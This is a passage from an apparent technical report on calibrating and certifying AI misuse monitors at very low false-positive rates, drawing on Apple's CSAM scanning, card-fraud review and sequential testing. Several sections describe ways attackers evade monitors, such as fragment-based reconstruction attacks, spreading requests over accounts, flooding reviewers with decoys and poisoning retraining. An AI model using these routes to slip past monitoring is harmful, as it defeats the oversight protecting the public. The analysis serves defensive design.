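Length may not explain all of it, because the repositories also contain code unlike anything in the short prompts. The design is also unstable. With the default number of heads, it flagged 7.8% of the long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that some designs of this type varied widely between training runs.

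Averaging over the whole prompt causes the opposite failure: it misses short attacks, because they barely change an average taken over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The paper describes the attention-weighted probe as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but in its main results that probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks.

The design that Google's researchers selected for further experiments averages over a rolling window of ten tokens:

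window score at t = Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ, summed over the ten tokens ending at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight the probe's attention gives it. The probe then takes the highest window score in the prompt. There are almost as many windows as tokens, but, as with Anthropic's smoothing, one stray token is rarely enough to cause a false alarm. The FPR on very long prompts was less than twice the FPR on short ones.

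The window has to be long enough to dilute a single high score. The moving average in the second row gives half its weight to the newest token and 87.5% to the latest three, so one high score can still dominate. That may be why it flagged 13.6% of the long prompts, although its probe was also simpler. In deployment, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window from training with a moving average because it requires storing only one number.

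Training on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling window but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the threshold was chosen without any sign that one probe would flag 82% of them. A company should therefore check its FPR separately for each range of prompt lengths. Even the selected probe's FPR of 1.2% is about 12,000 false positives per million harmless long prompts, and a company may not have three million such prompts to calibrate a stricter threshold.

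### Requiring several flags

A company can reduce false alarms per account by acting only after k flags. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless account reaches k flags in n messages is

Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

When n × f is small, this is close to (n × f)ᵏ ÷ k!, so requiring one more flag reduces the rate sharply. The table applies the formula to users who send 10,000 messages a year, with an average FPR of 1 in a million per message. In the last column, all the errors fall on 1% of users, whose FPR is therefore 1 in 10,000.

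| Flags required | Accounts wrongly flagged per million, errors spread evenly | Same, errors confined to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,950 | 6,320 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,640 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 800 |
| 7 | Practically 0 | 0.8 |

If errors were evenly spread, even a fairly loose monitor could support a strict rule for accounts. At an FPR of 0.05% per message, close to the flag rate of Anthropic's jailbreak monitor, a user who sends 10,000 messages a year would average five false flags. Requiring 20 flags in a year would reduce the false-positive rate per account to about 0.3 in a million.

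Errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If one user in 1,000 is a biologist whose harmless messages trigger the monitor 1% of the time, each biologist would get about 100 false flags a year. Nearly all of them would pass 20, and the FPR per account would be at least 1,000 in a million. Counting flags filters out random errors, but not errors that a monitor makes consistently on one user's work.

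### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

In August 2021 Apple published a design that used this arithmetic to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in photos that people upload to its iCloud service. It relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, which is a short fingerprint meant to stay the same when someone resizes or crops a picture. The system had five steps:

1. The phone compares each photo's fingerprint with an encrypted database of fingerprints of known CSAM.
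2. It uploads the encrypted result with the photo. Neither the phone nor Apple can yet tell whether there was a match.
3. Once an account passes a threshold number of matches, Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results, which include a low-resolution copy of each picture.
4. A second, independent hash checks those copies against the database.
5. Reviewers look at the copies. If they confirm CSAM, they disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation.

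Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches on 100 million photos that were not CSAM, and none on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To leave a safety margin, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million per photo and a photo library larger than any real one. It expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches per account, which it said would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Apple's public FAQ gave the same figure "per year", but the review states no period.

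Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls this procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody is trying to fool the system. It notes that the figures determine the size of the imaginary library but doesn't calculate it. The binomial formula gives about six million photos. For someone with 10,000 photos, a threshold of five matches would be enough to reach one in a trillion, so the threshold of 30 is there to protect people with very large libraries.

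Apple describes its assumed error rate of one in a million as two orders of magnitude more cautious than the measured rate of three in 100 million, but it is only about 33 times higher. The test on pornography found no matches in 500,000 pictures, which is consistent with an error rate of up to six in a million, so the test is too small to support the assumed rate for such pictures.

The high threshold also means that the system can miss small collections. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) describes the rate of missed matches as "moderate" but considers the system nearly certain to catch anyone who stores many known images. If only 35% of known images matched, a collection of 100 would still reach the threshold almost nine times in ten, but a collection of 50 almost never would.

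### Near-duplicates, forgeries and the end of the plan

The one-in-a-trillion figure depends on false matches being independent, but people often keep several nearly identical photos. Sarah Jamie Lewis pointed out in Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* that two copies with the same fingerprint would count twice towards the threshold. Apple's protocol relied on other parts of the system to prevent this. Without that safeguard, 30 near-identical photos with the same fingerprint would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold together, a million times the claimed rate. AI monitors have the same problem when a user slightly rewords and resends a harmless request that was blocked, so a company should count such retries as one flag.

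In Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, Lewis also objected that 100 million photos was a small test for a service of this size and that nobody outside Apple knew what the photos showed. Later evidence supports the concern about content. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 collisions between visibly different pictures, but they found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Apple reproduced their results.

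Those collisions are between pairs of photos in one set, so they don't directly give the rate of false matches against a CSAM database. As a pessimistic illustration, 12 collisions in about 20 billion pairs is one in 1.7 billion. If that rate applied to a database of a million similar portraits, each new portrait would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false match, almost 600 times Apple's assumption. An account with 10,000 portraits would still have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 matches, but an account with 50,000 would have a nearly 50% chance. A high threshold can therefore tolerate a large error in the assumed rate, but only until the expected number of false matches in an account gets close to the threshold.

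The calculation fails against deliberate forgeries, because the errors they cause aren't random. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) reports that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, anonymous programmers had altered pictures so that their fingerprints matched those of unrelated ones. They also released a toolkit for making more. Someone who knew the fingerprints of real CSAM could have sent a victim 30 innocent-looking forgeries and hoped the victim would save them.

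Apple meant its second hash and its reviewers to catch such forgeries. As Educated Guesswork points out, the second hash helps only if it stays secret, but Apple could replace it without changing the software on people's phones. An AI monitor that counts flags needs a similar check before a ban, because anyone who can put text in front of a user's AI agent, for example on a web page, might be able to trigger flags on that user's account.

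Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reported that Apple explained the decision in a 2023 letter to a child-safety group. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Apple's reasons were that scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to "bulk surveillance". Neither reason concerns the false-positive rate, and the system never ran at the scale needed to test that rate.

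### The sequential probability ratio test

A fixed count treats three flags in an hour the same as three flags in a year. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also takes account of the unflagged messages in between. After each message it updates a running total:

S = Σ ln( probability of this result from a malicious account ÷ probability from a harmless account )

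The company acts when S reaches ln A and clears the account when S falls to ln B. Setting A = 1/α and B = β keeps the chance of acting on a harmless account at or below α and the chance of clearing a malicious one at or below β. Wald's usual limits, A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α), are slightly less strict and meet these error rates only approximately.

The proof for α is short. Any series of results that leads to action is at least A times as probable from a malicious account as from a harmless one. Adding up all such series gives

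chance of acting on a malicious account ≥ A × chance of acting on a harmless account

The left side is at most 1, so the chance of acting on a harmless account is at most 1/A. This bound holds however many messages the account sends, so repeated checks no longer inflate the error rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent results with known probabilities, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

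Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of messages from harmless accounts and 10% of messages from malicious ones. Each flag adds ln(0.1 ÷ 0.0005) = 5.3 to the total, and each unflagged message subtracts 0.105. For an α of one in a million, the company acts when the total reaches 13.8. Three flags within a new account's first 22 messages are enough to reach that limit, provided the test has not already cleared the account. A malicious account would reach it after about 32 messages on average, or slightly more because the last flag usually overshoots. Under the earlier rule of 20 flags, it would take about 200 messages.

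An account that behaves well today may attack tomorrow. If the company never cleared anyone, 1,000 harmless messages would lower the total to about −102, and someone who then took over the account could send more than 200 extra messages before the total reached the limit. The company can instead restart the test whenever it clears an account. With β at 10%, that happens after 22 unflagged messages in a row, or up to 454 times in 10,000 messages. Each restart adds another chance of error, so the yearly bound rises to about 455 in a million. Raising the limit from 13.8 to 19.9 brings the bound back to one in a million, but the company then acts against the same attacker only after about 46 messages.

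The guarantee also depends on the assumed probabilities, so it doesn't cover the biologist whose messages trigger the monitor 1% of the time. If the company assumes 1% for every harmless account instead of 0.05%, the original bound holds for all harmless accounts with rates up to 1%, but each flag then adds only 2.3. Even without restarts, the average delay for a malicious account rises from about 32 messages to about 96.

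The test also cannot use flags alone to distinguish that biologist from an attacker who mixes in enough ordinary messages to be flagged 1% of the time. With the original settings, such an attacker's total tends to fall. Averaging the likelihood ratios for several assumed attack rates would catch more slow attackers and keep the same bound for harmless accounts, but only where the two groups' flag rates differ. Using the monitor's full scores could also help, since a biologist's flagged messages may score lower than an attacker's. That would require reliable estimates of how often each score occurs, which are hard to get for malicious accounts.

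### What waiting costs

The harm from waiting for several flags before acting depends on what happens after each one. If the monitor has 90% recall and every flag triggers a fallback, an attacker who reaches three flags on each account gets about one harmful answer for every three accounts. If the company only records the flags, the attacker also gets the three flagged answers from each account. One answer may be enough if it supplies a missing step in making a weapon, so flag counts are better suited to bans and investigations than to deciding whether to block an answer.

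Some harmful conversations never produce a high score at any one point. In the Gemini tests, the selected rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that became malicious gradually over several turns, compared with 9% of short, direct ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe reconstruction attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments, for instance among the functions of a program, and asks the model to reassemble it. Adding up separate scores doesn't help if every fragment scores low, so the monitor has to read the fragments together. These attacks often become easier to detect once the model starts to answer.

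Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. An attacker could evade a rule that bans an account at its third flag by abandoning each account after two. A company can respond by pooling flags from accounts that share a payment card, device or network, but this also combines their false flags. If 1,000 people on a university network each send 10,000 messages a year, an FPR of one in a million per message produces about ten false flags a year for the group. A three-flag rule would then wrongly flag the network almost every year.

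## Human review, delayed labels and drift in fraud detection

If people check every flag before a company acts on it, the monitor can run at a false-positive rate far above one in a million. Card-fraud teams work this way, and most of the cards they investigate turn out not to have been used fraudulently. But these teams eventually learn about much of the fraud they missed, because cardholders complain. An AI company seldom hears about the misuse its monitor missed, so reviewing flags can't keep the monitor accurate in the same way.

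### How a card-fraud team works

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. Automatic checks and simple blocking rules refuse some payments within milliseconds. Hand-written rules and a classifier then score the authorised payments. Investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and record each one as genuine or fraudulent. When they confirm a fraud, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments.

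The number of alerts depends on how many cards the staff can check, which the study put at 100 a day. Its larger dataset covers 54.8 million online payments, 0.24% of them fraudulent, over 296 days, or about 185,000 payments a day. The staff can therefore check about 540 cards per million payments. With the same staff, an AI service with 100 million conversations a day could check one conversation per million.

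Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judge a fraud classifier by its precision among the limited number of alerts that staff can check, since AUROC doesn't account for that limit. They calculate precision by card because several fraudulent payments on one card lead to only one investigation.

Investigators' labels are available the same day, but only for the cards they checked. Other frauds are discovered when cardholders dispute a payment, which can take weeks. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, the system labels it genuine. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that these late labels took a week to arrive.

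When all the labels are pooled to train one classifier, the late labels far outnumber the investigators' findings. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaged their scores. The table gives results on the larger dataset.

| Training labels | Precision by payment | Precision by card | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
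| Investigators' findings only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Every payment of the past week (unrealistic) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

Separating the labels raised the number of fraudulent cards found from 25 to 37 a day, with no extra investigations. The classifier trained only on investigators' findings had the lowest AUROC, yet it beat the one trained on the true label of every recent payment. It had trained mostly on payments that an earlier classifier had found suspicious, so it learned to tell frauds from the legitimate payments that most resembled them. An AI company's reviewed flags are similarly valuable, and the company should not let millions of easy, harmless conversations outweigh them in training.

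Even with the best method, 63% of the investigated cards were genuine. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, report similar figures for data from the payment company Worldline. Overall, 0.13% of cards were fraudulent, rising to 23% of those scoring above 0.95 and 62% of those above 0.99. If only one card in a million had been fraudulent, about 0.12% of the cards scoring above 0.99 with the same classifier would have been fraudulent.

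### Missed harm stays out of the data

A system has a selective-labels problem when its own decisions determine which cases get labeled. Suppose an AI service receives 50 attacks a day of a familiar kind and 50 of an unfamiliar kind, and its monitor catches 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Reviewers confirm 45 familiar attacks and five unfamiliar ones. If the company treats all unflagged traffic as harmless, 45 of the 50 unfamiliar attacks enter the training data with the wrong label. Retraining on this data teaches the monitor to ignore such attacks, so reviewers see even fewer of them the next month. Meanwhile, these attacks look rare in the company's records.

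Late labels give fraud teams a partial remedy, because they reveal many of the frauds that investigators never saw. Some victims of AI misuse, such as people who lose money to a scam, may also complain. But someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it, and there may be no victim until much later. Labelling the remaining conversations harmless after a month, as the card company does with undisputed payments, would mislabel every missed attack.

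Reweighting the data doesn't solve the problem. A standard correction gives more weight to cases that the system was unlikely to select, so that the training data looks more like all traffic. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the investigators' findings, precision by payment fell from 73% to 68% in the larger dataset and from 73% to 59% in the smaller one. They think this happened because the riskiest payments were the most likely to be selected, so the correction reduced the influence of the most useful examples. Reweighting also can't supply examples of a kind of attack that is missing from the reviewed cases.

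The usual advice is to spend part of the review budget on cases that the classifier does not flag as suspicious. Soemers, Brys and colleagues argue in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* that fraud models need such exploration to adapt as behaviour changes. In experiments by Carcillo and colleagues, however, precision was significantly worse when five of each day's 100 checks went to random payments than when all 100 went to the riskiest.

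That result is unsurprising over 60 days. About 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, so 300 random checks would find only 0.6 frauds on average. The experiment shows that exploration makes detection worse in the short term, but it did not run long enough to show whether exploration helps when a new kind of fraud appears, which is the main reason for doing it.

Carcillo and colleagues got better results with less work by adding 1,000 random payments to the training data each day and labelling them genuine without checking. This improved precision by almost 6%, although about two of every 1,000 labels would be wrong. On an AI service where one conversation in a million is harmful, the same procedure would add about one wrong label every 1,000 days. It helps the monitor learn what ordinary traffic looks like, but it can't reveal new attacks.

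### Why random review finds almost nothing

Only random review can find missed harm without depending on some detector's judgement. It works tolerably for card fraud, where 1,000 random payments contain about two frauds. On the example AI service, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations a day and misses ten, which is one in every ten million conversations. Staff who read 1,000 random conversations a day would find a missed one about every 27 years on average. To have a 95% chance of finding one, they would have to read about 30 million conversations.

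Reviewers are more likely to read a message from an attacker who sends many, but still not likely enough. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of an attacker's 100 queries, they would have to read 3% of all users' queries.

A company can search more efficiently by having a stronger model read the random sample first. If the model read a million conversations a day and passed the 100 most suspicious to people, they could find one missed attack every ten days, provided the attack was among those 100. People would not see attacks that the stronger model ranked too low, though these may differ from the ones the monitor misses. Reading a sample from just below the threshold, as in the collider example, has the same limitation.

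The company also learns about new attacks from outside red-teamers, researchers and forums where people share jailbreaks. It can then search its old logs for similar conversations and label what it finds. This avoids reading millions of random conversations, but it works only for attacks that somebody has disclosed.

### Reviewing the most suspicious queries

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that human review makes a very low FPR unnecessary for stopping biological misuse. He proposes removing dangerous biology knowledge from the main model and offering it through a separate service. Customers would have to prove their identity and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several monitors would score each query, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone they caught seeking a weapon would be banned and reported to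 the FBI.

Greenblatt assumes that a would-be attacker needs hours of advice, spread over at least 100 queries. If people can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a harmful query has a 5% chance of being among them, then

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The monitor misses 95% of harmful queries and has an FPR 1,000 times higher than one in a million, yet almost every attacker gets caught. Greenblatt considers review rates from 0.01% of queries for cybercrime on a general service to 1% for the biology service. The next table shows how many reviewers these rates would require if each read 100 queries a day, at about five minutes per query.

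| Share of queries reviewed | Reviewers for 1 million queries a day | Reviewers for 100 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | Less than 1 | 1 |

The argument is convincing for a small, expensive service. If an expert costs $100 an hour, reviewing 0.1% of queries adds less than a cent to the price of each query. Reviewing the same share on a general chatbot would take 1,000 people, and companies seem to have far fewer for this work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

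The 99.4% chance of catching an attacker also depends on how many queries the attacker needs. Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough, so between one and 30 queries could be dangerous. With ten queries, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 40%. If 200 people each sent 100 queries, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped. He proposes tracking the number of cases, so that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the service or make its checks much more reliable.

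A more serious objection is that attackers may fool the automated monitors, which the plan still relies on to choose what human reviewers read. Attacks on detection systems often succeed in half or more of attempts. Greenblatt replies that the monitors can be quite weak, since 5% recall is enough, and that attackers can't practise against them because every attempt risks a ban. Using several different monitors also makes it harder to fool them all at once.

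The reply addresses attacks that usually work, but not attacks that always work. A recall of 5% could mean that each harmful query has a 5% chance of being selected. It could also mean that 5% of attackers use phrasing the monitors always catch and the other 95% use phrasing they never catch, in which case the chance of catching an attacker stays at 5% however many queries they send. Attackers can also practise on open models set up to resemble the real system. Greenblatt wants red teams to try this, and would accept the system only if sending about 50 varied queries would almost certainly get them caught. This test measures the chance of catching a skilled person over a whole series of queries, which is the quantity that matters.

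### Reviewers' own mistakes

A fraud investigator can phone the cardholder, who usually knows whether the payment was genuine, but someone reviewing an AI conversation has no comparable person to ask. The user's explanation is weak evidence because an attacker would also offer an innocent one, so the reviewer's label is often only an informed opinion about intent.

This makes the second stage of Greenblatt's plan harder. A biology service with a million queries a day would send 1,000 of them to reviewers. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, the service would ban about ten innocent customers a day and report them to the FBI. To keep wrongful bans to one per million queries, reviewers could wrongly confirm at most one in 1,000 of the harmless queries they see.

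A second reviewer could recheck the few cases that the first confirms. If their errors were independent, two reviewers who each wrongly confirmed 1% of harmless cases would both confirm only one in 10,000. But a virologist's question that alarms one reviewer will probably alarm another, so the second reviewer should have different evidence, such as the customer's employer and their stated purpose at sign-up. The identity checks in Greenblatt's plan would let the company contact the customer's laboratory before acting.

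Reviewers can also miss real attacks, especially when they rarely see one. With 5% recall, an FPR of 0.1% and one harmful query in a million, one reviewed query in 20,000 would be harmful. A reviewer reading 100 a day would see a harmful one about every 200 working days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may ignore further alerts after too many false alarms, and Axelsson feared the same of security officers. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands. They were not professional reviewers, but their behavior shows how easily people approve things out of habit.

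Planting known attacks in the queue would help with both problems. With one planted case in every 100, each reviewer would see an attack a day, and the company could measure how many they missed. It could also plant harmless cases with well-established labels to measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm an attack. The planted cases must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

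### Privacy and appeals

Even a low review rate can expose some of almost every regular user's messages. If a company reviewed 0.1% of messages, chosen evenly across users, someone who sent 10,000 messages a year would have about ten read by a stranger. In practice, reviewers would mostly read messages from people whose work looks suspicious. Greenblatt suggests removing some personal details before review, but thinks companies should mostly tell users not to expect privacy when they use powerful models.

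Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. For safety review, OpenAI has described a stricter plan. Automated systems would detect problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". OpenAI also plans to encrypt messages so that even its staff can't read them. This plan would require a low FPR for escalation, and encryption could make random audits and searches of old logs difficult or impossible.

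Appeals let users correct some mistakes by reviewers and monitors. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends them to limit the damage from errors that no classifier can avoid. Its example of a well-chosen balance between false positives and false negatives is Gmail's spam filter, which had an FPR of 0.05%. That rate is tolerable partly because users can retrieve a wrongly filtered email themselves, whereas a banned user has to persuade the company to lift the ban. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), users can appeal by email or through support, and the company reverses its action if the appeal succeeds.

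Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for account bans in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures are in the company's previous report.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
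| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of wrongful bans is hard to infer from this, because appeals are another case of selective labels. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.37% of the bans in 2026 were wrong. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, 10.6% were, or about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably much too high, since spammers and people running many accounts have little reason to appeal. The figures also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

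Even the lower estimate is far above the rate suggested earlier for automatic bans. At one wrongful ban per million account-years, it would take 84 billion accounts to produce 42,000 wrongful bans in six months. Police referrals are even harder to assess because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no baseline to compare its more than 200 referrals with.

### When harmless traffic changes

A threshold goes out of date when the scores of harmless conversations change, which researchers call drift. New users bring new subjects, and a new product may attract many users from one profession. A new version of the model changes the activations that a probe reads, so the old threshold may give a different false-positive rate even if users send the same messages.

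A very low FPR is unusually sensitive to drift. In the table, harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold stays fixed.

| Change in harmless scores | FPR that was 5% | FPR that was 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 6.1% | 1.6 in a million |
| Mean rises by 0.5 standard deviations | 12.6% | 10.5 in a million |
| Spread grows by 10% | 6.7% | 7.8 in a million |

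A small group of conversations can raise the overall FPR as much as a general shift in traffic. If a new laboratory tool brought in 1% of traffic and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of its conversations, the FPR would rise by ten in a million.

Drift can make a card-fraud classifier less precise if it isn't updated. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared three approaches when late labels took 15 days to arrive. In the smaller dataset, precision by card was 20% for a classifier that was never updated, 24% for one that learned daily from late labels, and 38% for a method that combined late labels with investigators' recent findings. In the larger dataset, the figures were 23%, 24% and 38%. Late labels alone were only slightly better than no updates, so most of the benefit came from the investigators' findings.

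*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in which label is correct for a given input. An AI company can still detect drift in the scores of harmless traffic without labelling anything. Nearly all its traffic is harmless, so the distribution of scores for all traffic is almost the same as for harmless traffic alone.

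It should look for this drift at a looser threshold as well as the real one. On a service with a million conversations a day, the drift in the first row of the table would raise false flags at the real threshold from one a day to 1.6, which nobody would notice. At a threshold that normally flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, the same drift would raise the daily count from 100 to about 148, well outside the usual daily variation.

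Changes in attacks are much harder to see. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that adversarial drift happens in the fraudulent class, as criminals adapt to the detector, and that little is known about how they adapt. If attackers switched to phrasing the monitor missed, the score distribution of 100 million conversations would look the same as before. Recall could fall from 90% to 10% while the FPR stayed on target.

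### Recalibrating the threshold

A company can rerun the umbrella algorithm on recent traffic to account for drift in the scores of harmless inputs. A larger service can calibrate on more recent traffic because it collects enough data sooner.

| Conversations a day | Time to collect 3 million | Time to collect 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 43 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 1 million | 3 days | 10 days |
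| 100,000 | 30 days | 100 days |

The largest services should not calibrate on only the first few hours of data they collect, because traffic on a Monday morning differs from traffic on a Saturday night. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measures similar shifts in Belgian card transactions over three months and uses the resulting clusters to improve detection. Randomly sampling one in 70 of a week's conversations on the largest service would give 10 million that cover the whole weekly cycle. The smallest service collects data so slowly that its oldest calibration data may predate the current model.

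For a new model version, the company can run the monitor in shadow mode before launch and calibrate the threshold on those scores. A new product has no past traffic, so its first threshold is a guess. It would be safer to start with mild responses, such as fallbacks, and add automatic bans only once there is enough data.

Adaptive conformal methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjust continuously instead of recalibrating at intervals. One version moves the threshold q after every harmless case:

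new q = q + η × (flag − α)

Here flag is 1 if the monitor wrongly flagged the case and 0 otherwise, α is the target FPR, and η is the step size. A false flag raises the threshold by almost η, and every correctly cleared case lowers it by a tiny amount. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

false flags ÷ T − α = (final q − initial q) ÷ (η × T)

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the right side shrinks towards zero as T grows. The long-run FPR therefore approaches α no matter how the traffic drifts.

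The method learns from false flags, which occur about once every ten cases at a target of 10% but only about once every million cases at a target of one in a million. Suppose scores are logits, η is 0.5, and a new model version lowers all harmless scores by two logits. The threshold is then two logits too high, so the monitor misses attacks it used to catch. The rule lowers the threshold by only 0.5 logits per million harmless cases, so it needs about four million to recover. That takes an hour on the largest service in the table and 40 days on the smallest.

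A larger step speeds up recovery but makes the threshold jump further after each false flag. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a monitor that flagged nothing in nine million cases and then wrongly flagged ten people in the next million would meet the target exactly. A company could instead track the score that one harmless case in 10,000 exceeds, which gives 100 signals per million cases, and move the strict threshold by the same amount whenever that score changes. But this assumes that the most extreme scores shift by the same amount as the less extreme ones.

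The method also has to wait for reviewers to determine which flags were false. If it counted every flag as false, 20 real attacks in quick succession would raise the threshold by ten logits and let later ones through.

### Attackers who flood the reviewers

Decoys could raise the threshold of a monitor with a cap on flags. They would also raise an adaptive threshold, because reviewers would correctly label them as false flags. Retraining on the decoys as hard negatives could also make the monitor less likely to flag requests written in the same style, which the attacker could then use for a real request.

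A simpler strategy for an attacker is to overwhelm the reviewers with decoys. Suppose a team can read 100 cases a day and normally receives 80. If someone sends 1,000 decoys in one day, 980 cases are left unread that day. The team can clear only 20 extra cases a day, so it needs 49 days to clear the backlog. If it reads cases in random order, a real attack sent on the day of the flood has about a 9% chance of being read that day. If it reads the highest-scoring cases first and the decoys score higher than the attack, the chance is zero.

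Grouping cases before review removes much of the attacker's advantage. Fraud investigators check all of a card's recent payments together, and an AI company could likewise put all of an account's flags into one case. It could also group near-identical messages from different accounts and read a few from each group. The attacker would then need many accounts and many kinds of decoy. Greenblatt's identity checks would make the accounts harder to get, because each would require a real person's documents.

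The company should also keep decoys out of automatic retraining and recalibration until someone has looked at the whole group. Greenblatt similarly warns that attackers could try to use false examples to poison a system that would learn from newly reported jailbreaks. During a flood, fallbacks can continue as usual because they don't wait for a reviewer, and the company can pause accounts with many flags until the staff catch up. But automatic pauses are based on unreviewed flags, so if the monitor had a high FPR and relied on reviewers to correct for it, the pauses would lock out many harmless users.

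## Measuring and certifying an error rate of one in a million

A company can certify that a monitor's false-positive rate is below one in a million by running it on a few million recent conversations and counting the false positives. Staff need to read only the flagged conversations, so a large service can finish within days. The certified rate is an average over all users and does not measure recall. Services with too little traffic have to extrapolate from less extreme scores, and in published tests these extrapolations were typically off by a factor of several.

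### Counting false flags at a fixed threshold

Suppose a company has already chosen its threshold, for example with the umbrella algorithm, and then runs the monitor on n new harmless conversations. If the monitor flags none of them, the 95% upper bound on its FPR is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. For a bound of one in a million, n has to be about three million, the same minimum as for setting the threshold. If the monitor wrongly flags x conversations, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p that solves

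Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to x

If the true FPR were higher than p, the monitor would have had less than a 5% chance of raising so few false flags. The umbrella algorithm uses the same sum but fixes the rate and searches for a threshold.

| False positives | Harmless cases needed for a bound of one in a million | Measured FPR, per million | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.5 in a million |
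|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 0.21 | 31% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 0.48 | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 0.59 | 77% |

The last column shows that a monitor with half the allowed error rate would still fail the smallest test, which uses three million cases, almost four times in five. That makes the smallest test a poor choice, and a company that can get 17 million cases should plan to use them from the start.

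Estimating the FPR takes more data than bounding it. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by its square root, so an estimate within 20%, with 95% confidence, needs about 100 false positives. At an FPR of one in a million, that takes about 100 million harmless cases. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for face and fingerprint recognition. The number of cases needed to get within 10% is about 370 divided by the error rate, or 370 million at one in a million. Getting within 1% would take 38 billion. Fallahi and colleagues applied their method to 62 biometric datasets and found that many published error rates could be far from the true ones.

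### Why only flagged cases need labels

Nobody could read 17 million conversations to confirm that they are harmless, but nobody has to. The FPR is

FPR = false flags ÷ harmless cases = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − prevalence)

The number of false flags depends only on flagged cases. Harm is so rare that the number of harmless cases is almost the same as the total. Even if 100 conversations in a million were harmful, treating all traffic as harmless would change the measured false-positive rate by only 0.01% of its value.

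Suppose a monitor flags 170 of 100 million conversations. If the company reads none of them and counts every flag as false, the 95% upper bound on the FPR is 1.93 in a million. If staff read the 170 conversations and find that 90 are harmful, 80 false flags remain and the bound falls to 0.96 in a million. Flags that reviewers can't agree on should count as false, since that can only raise the bound.

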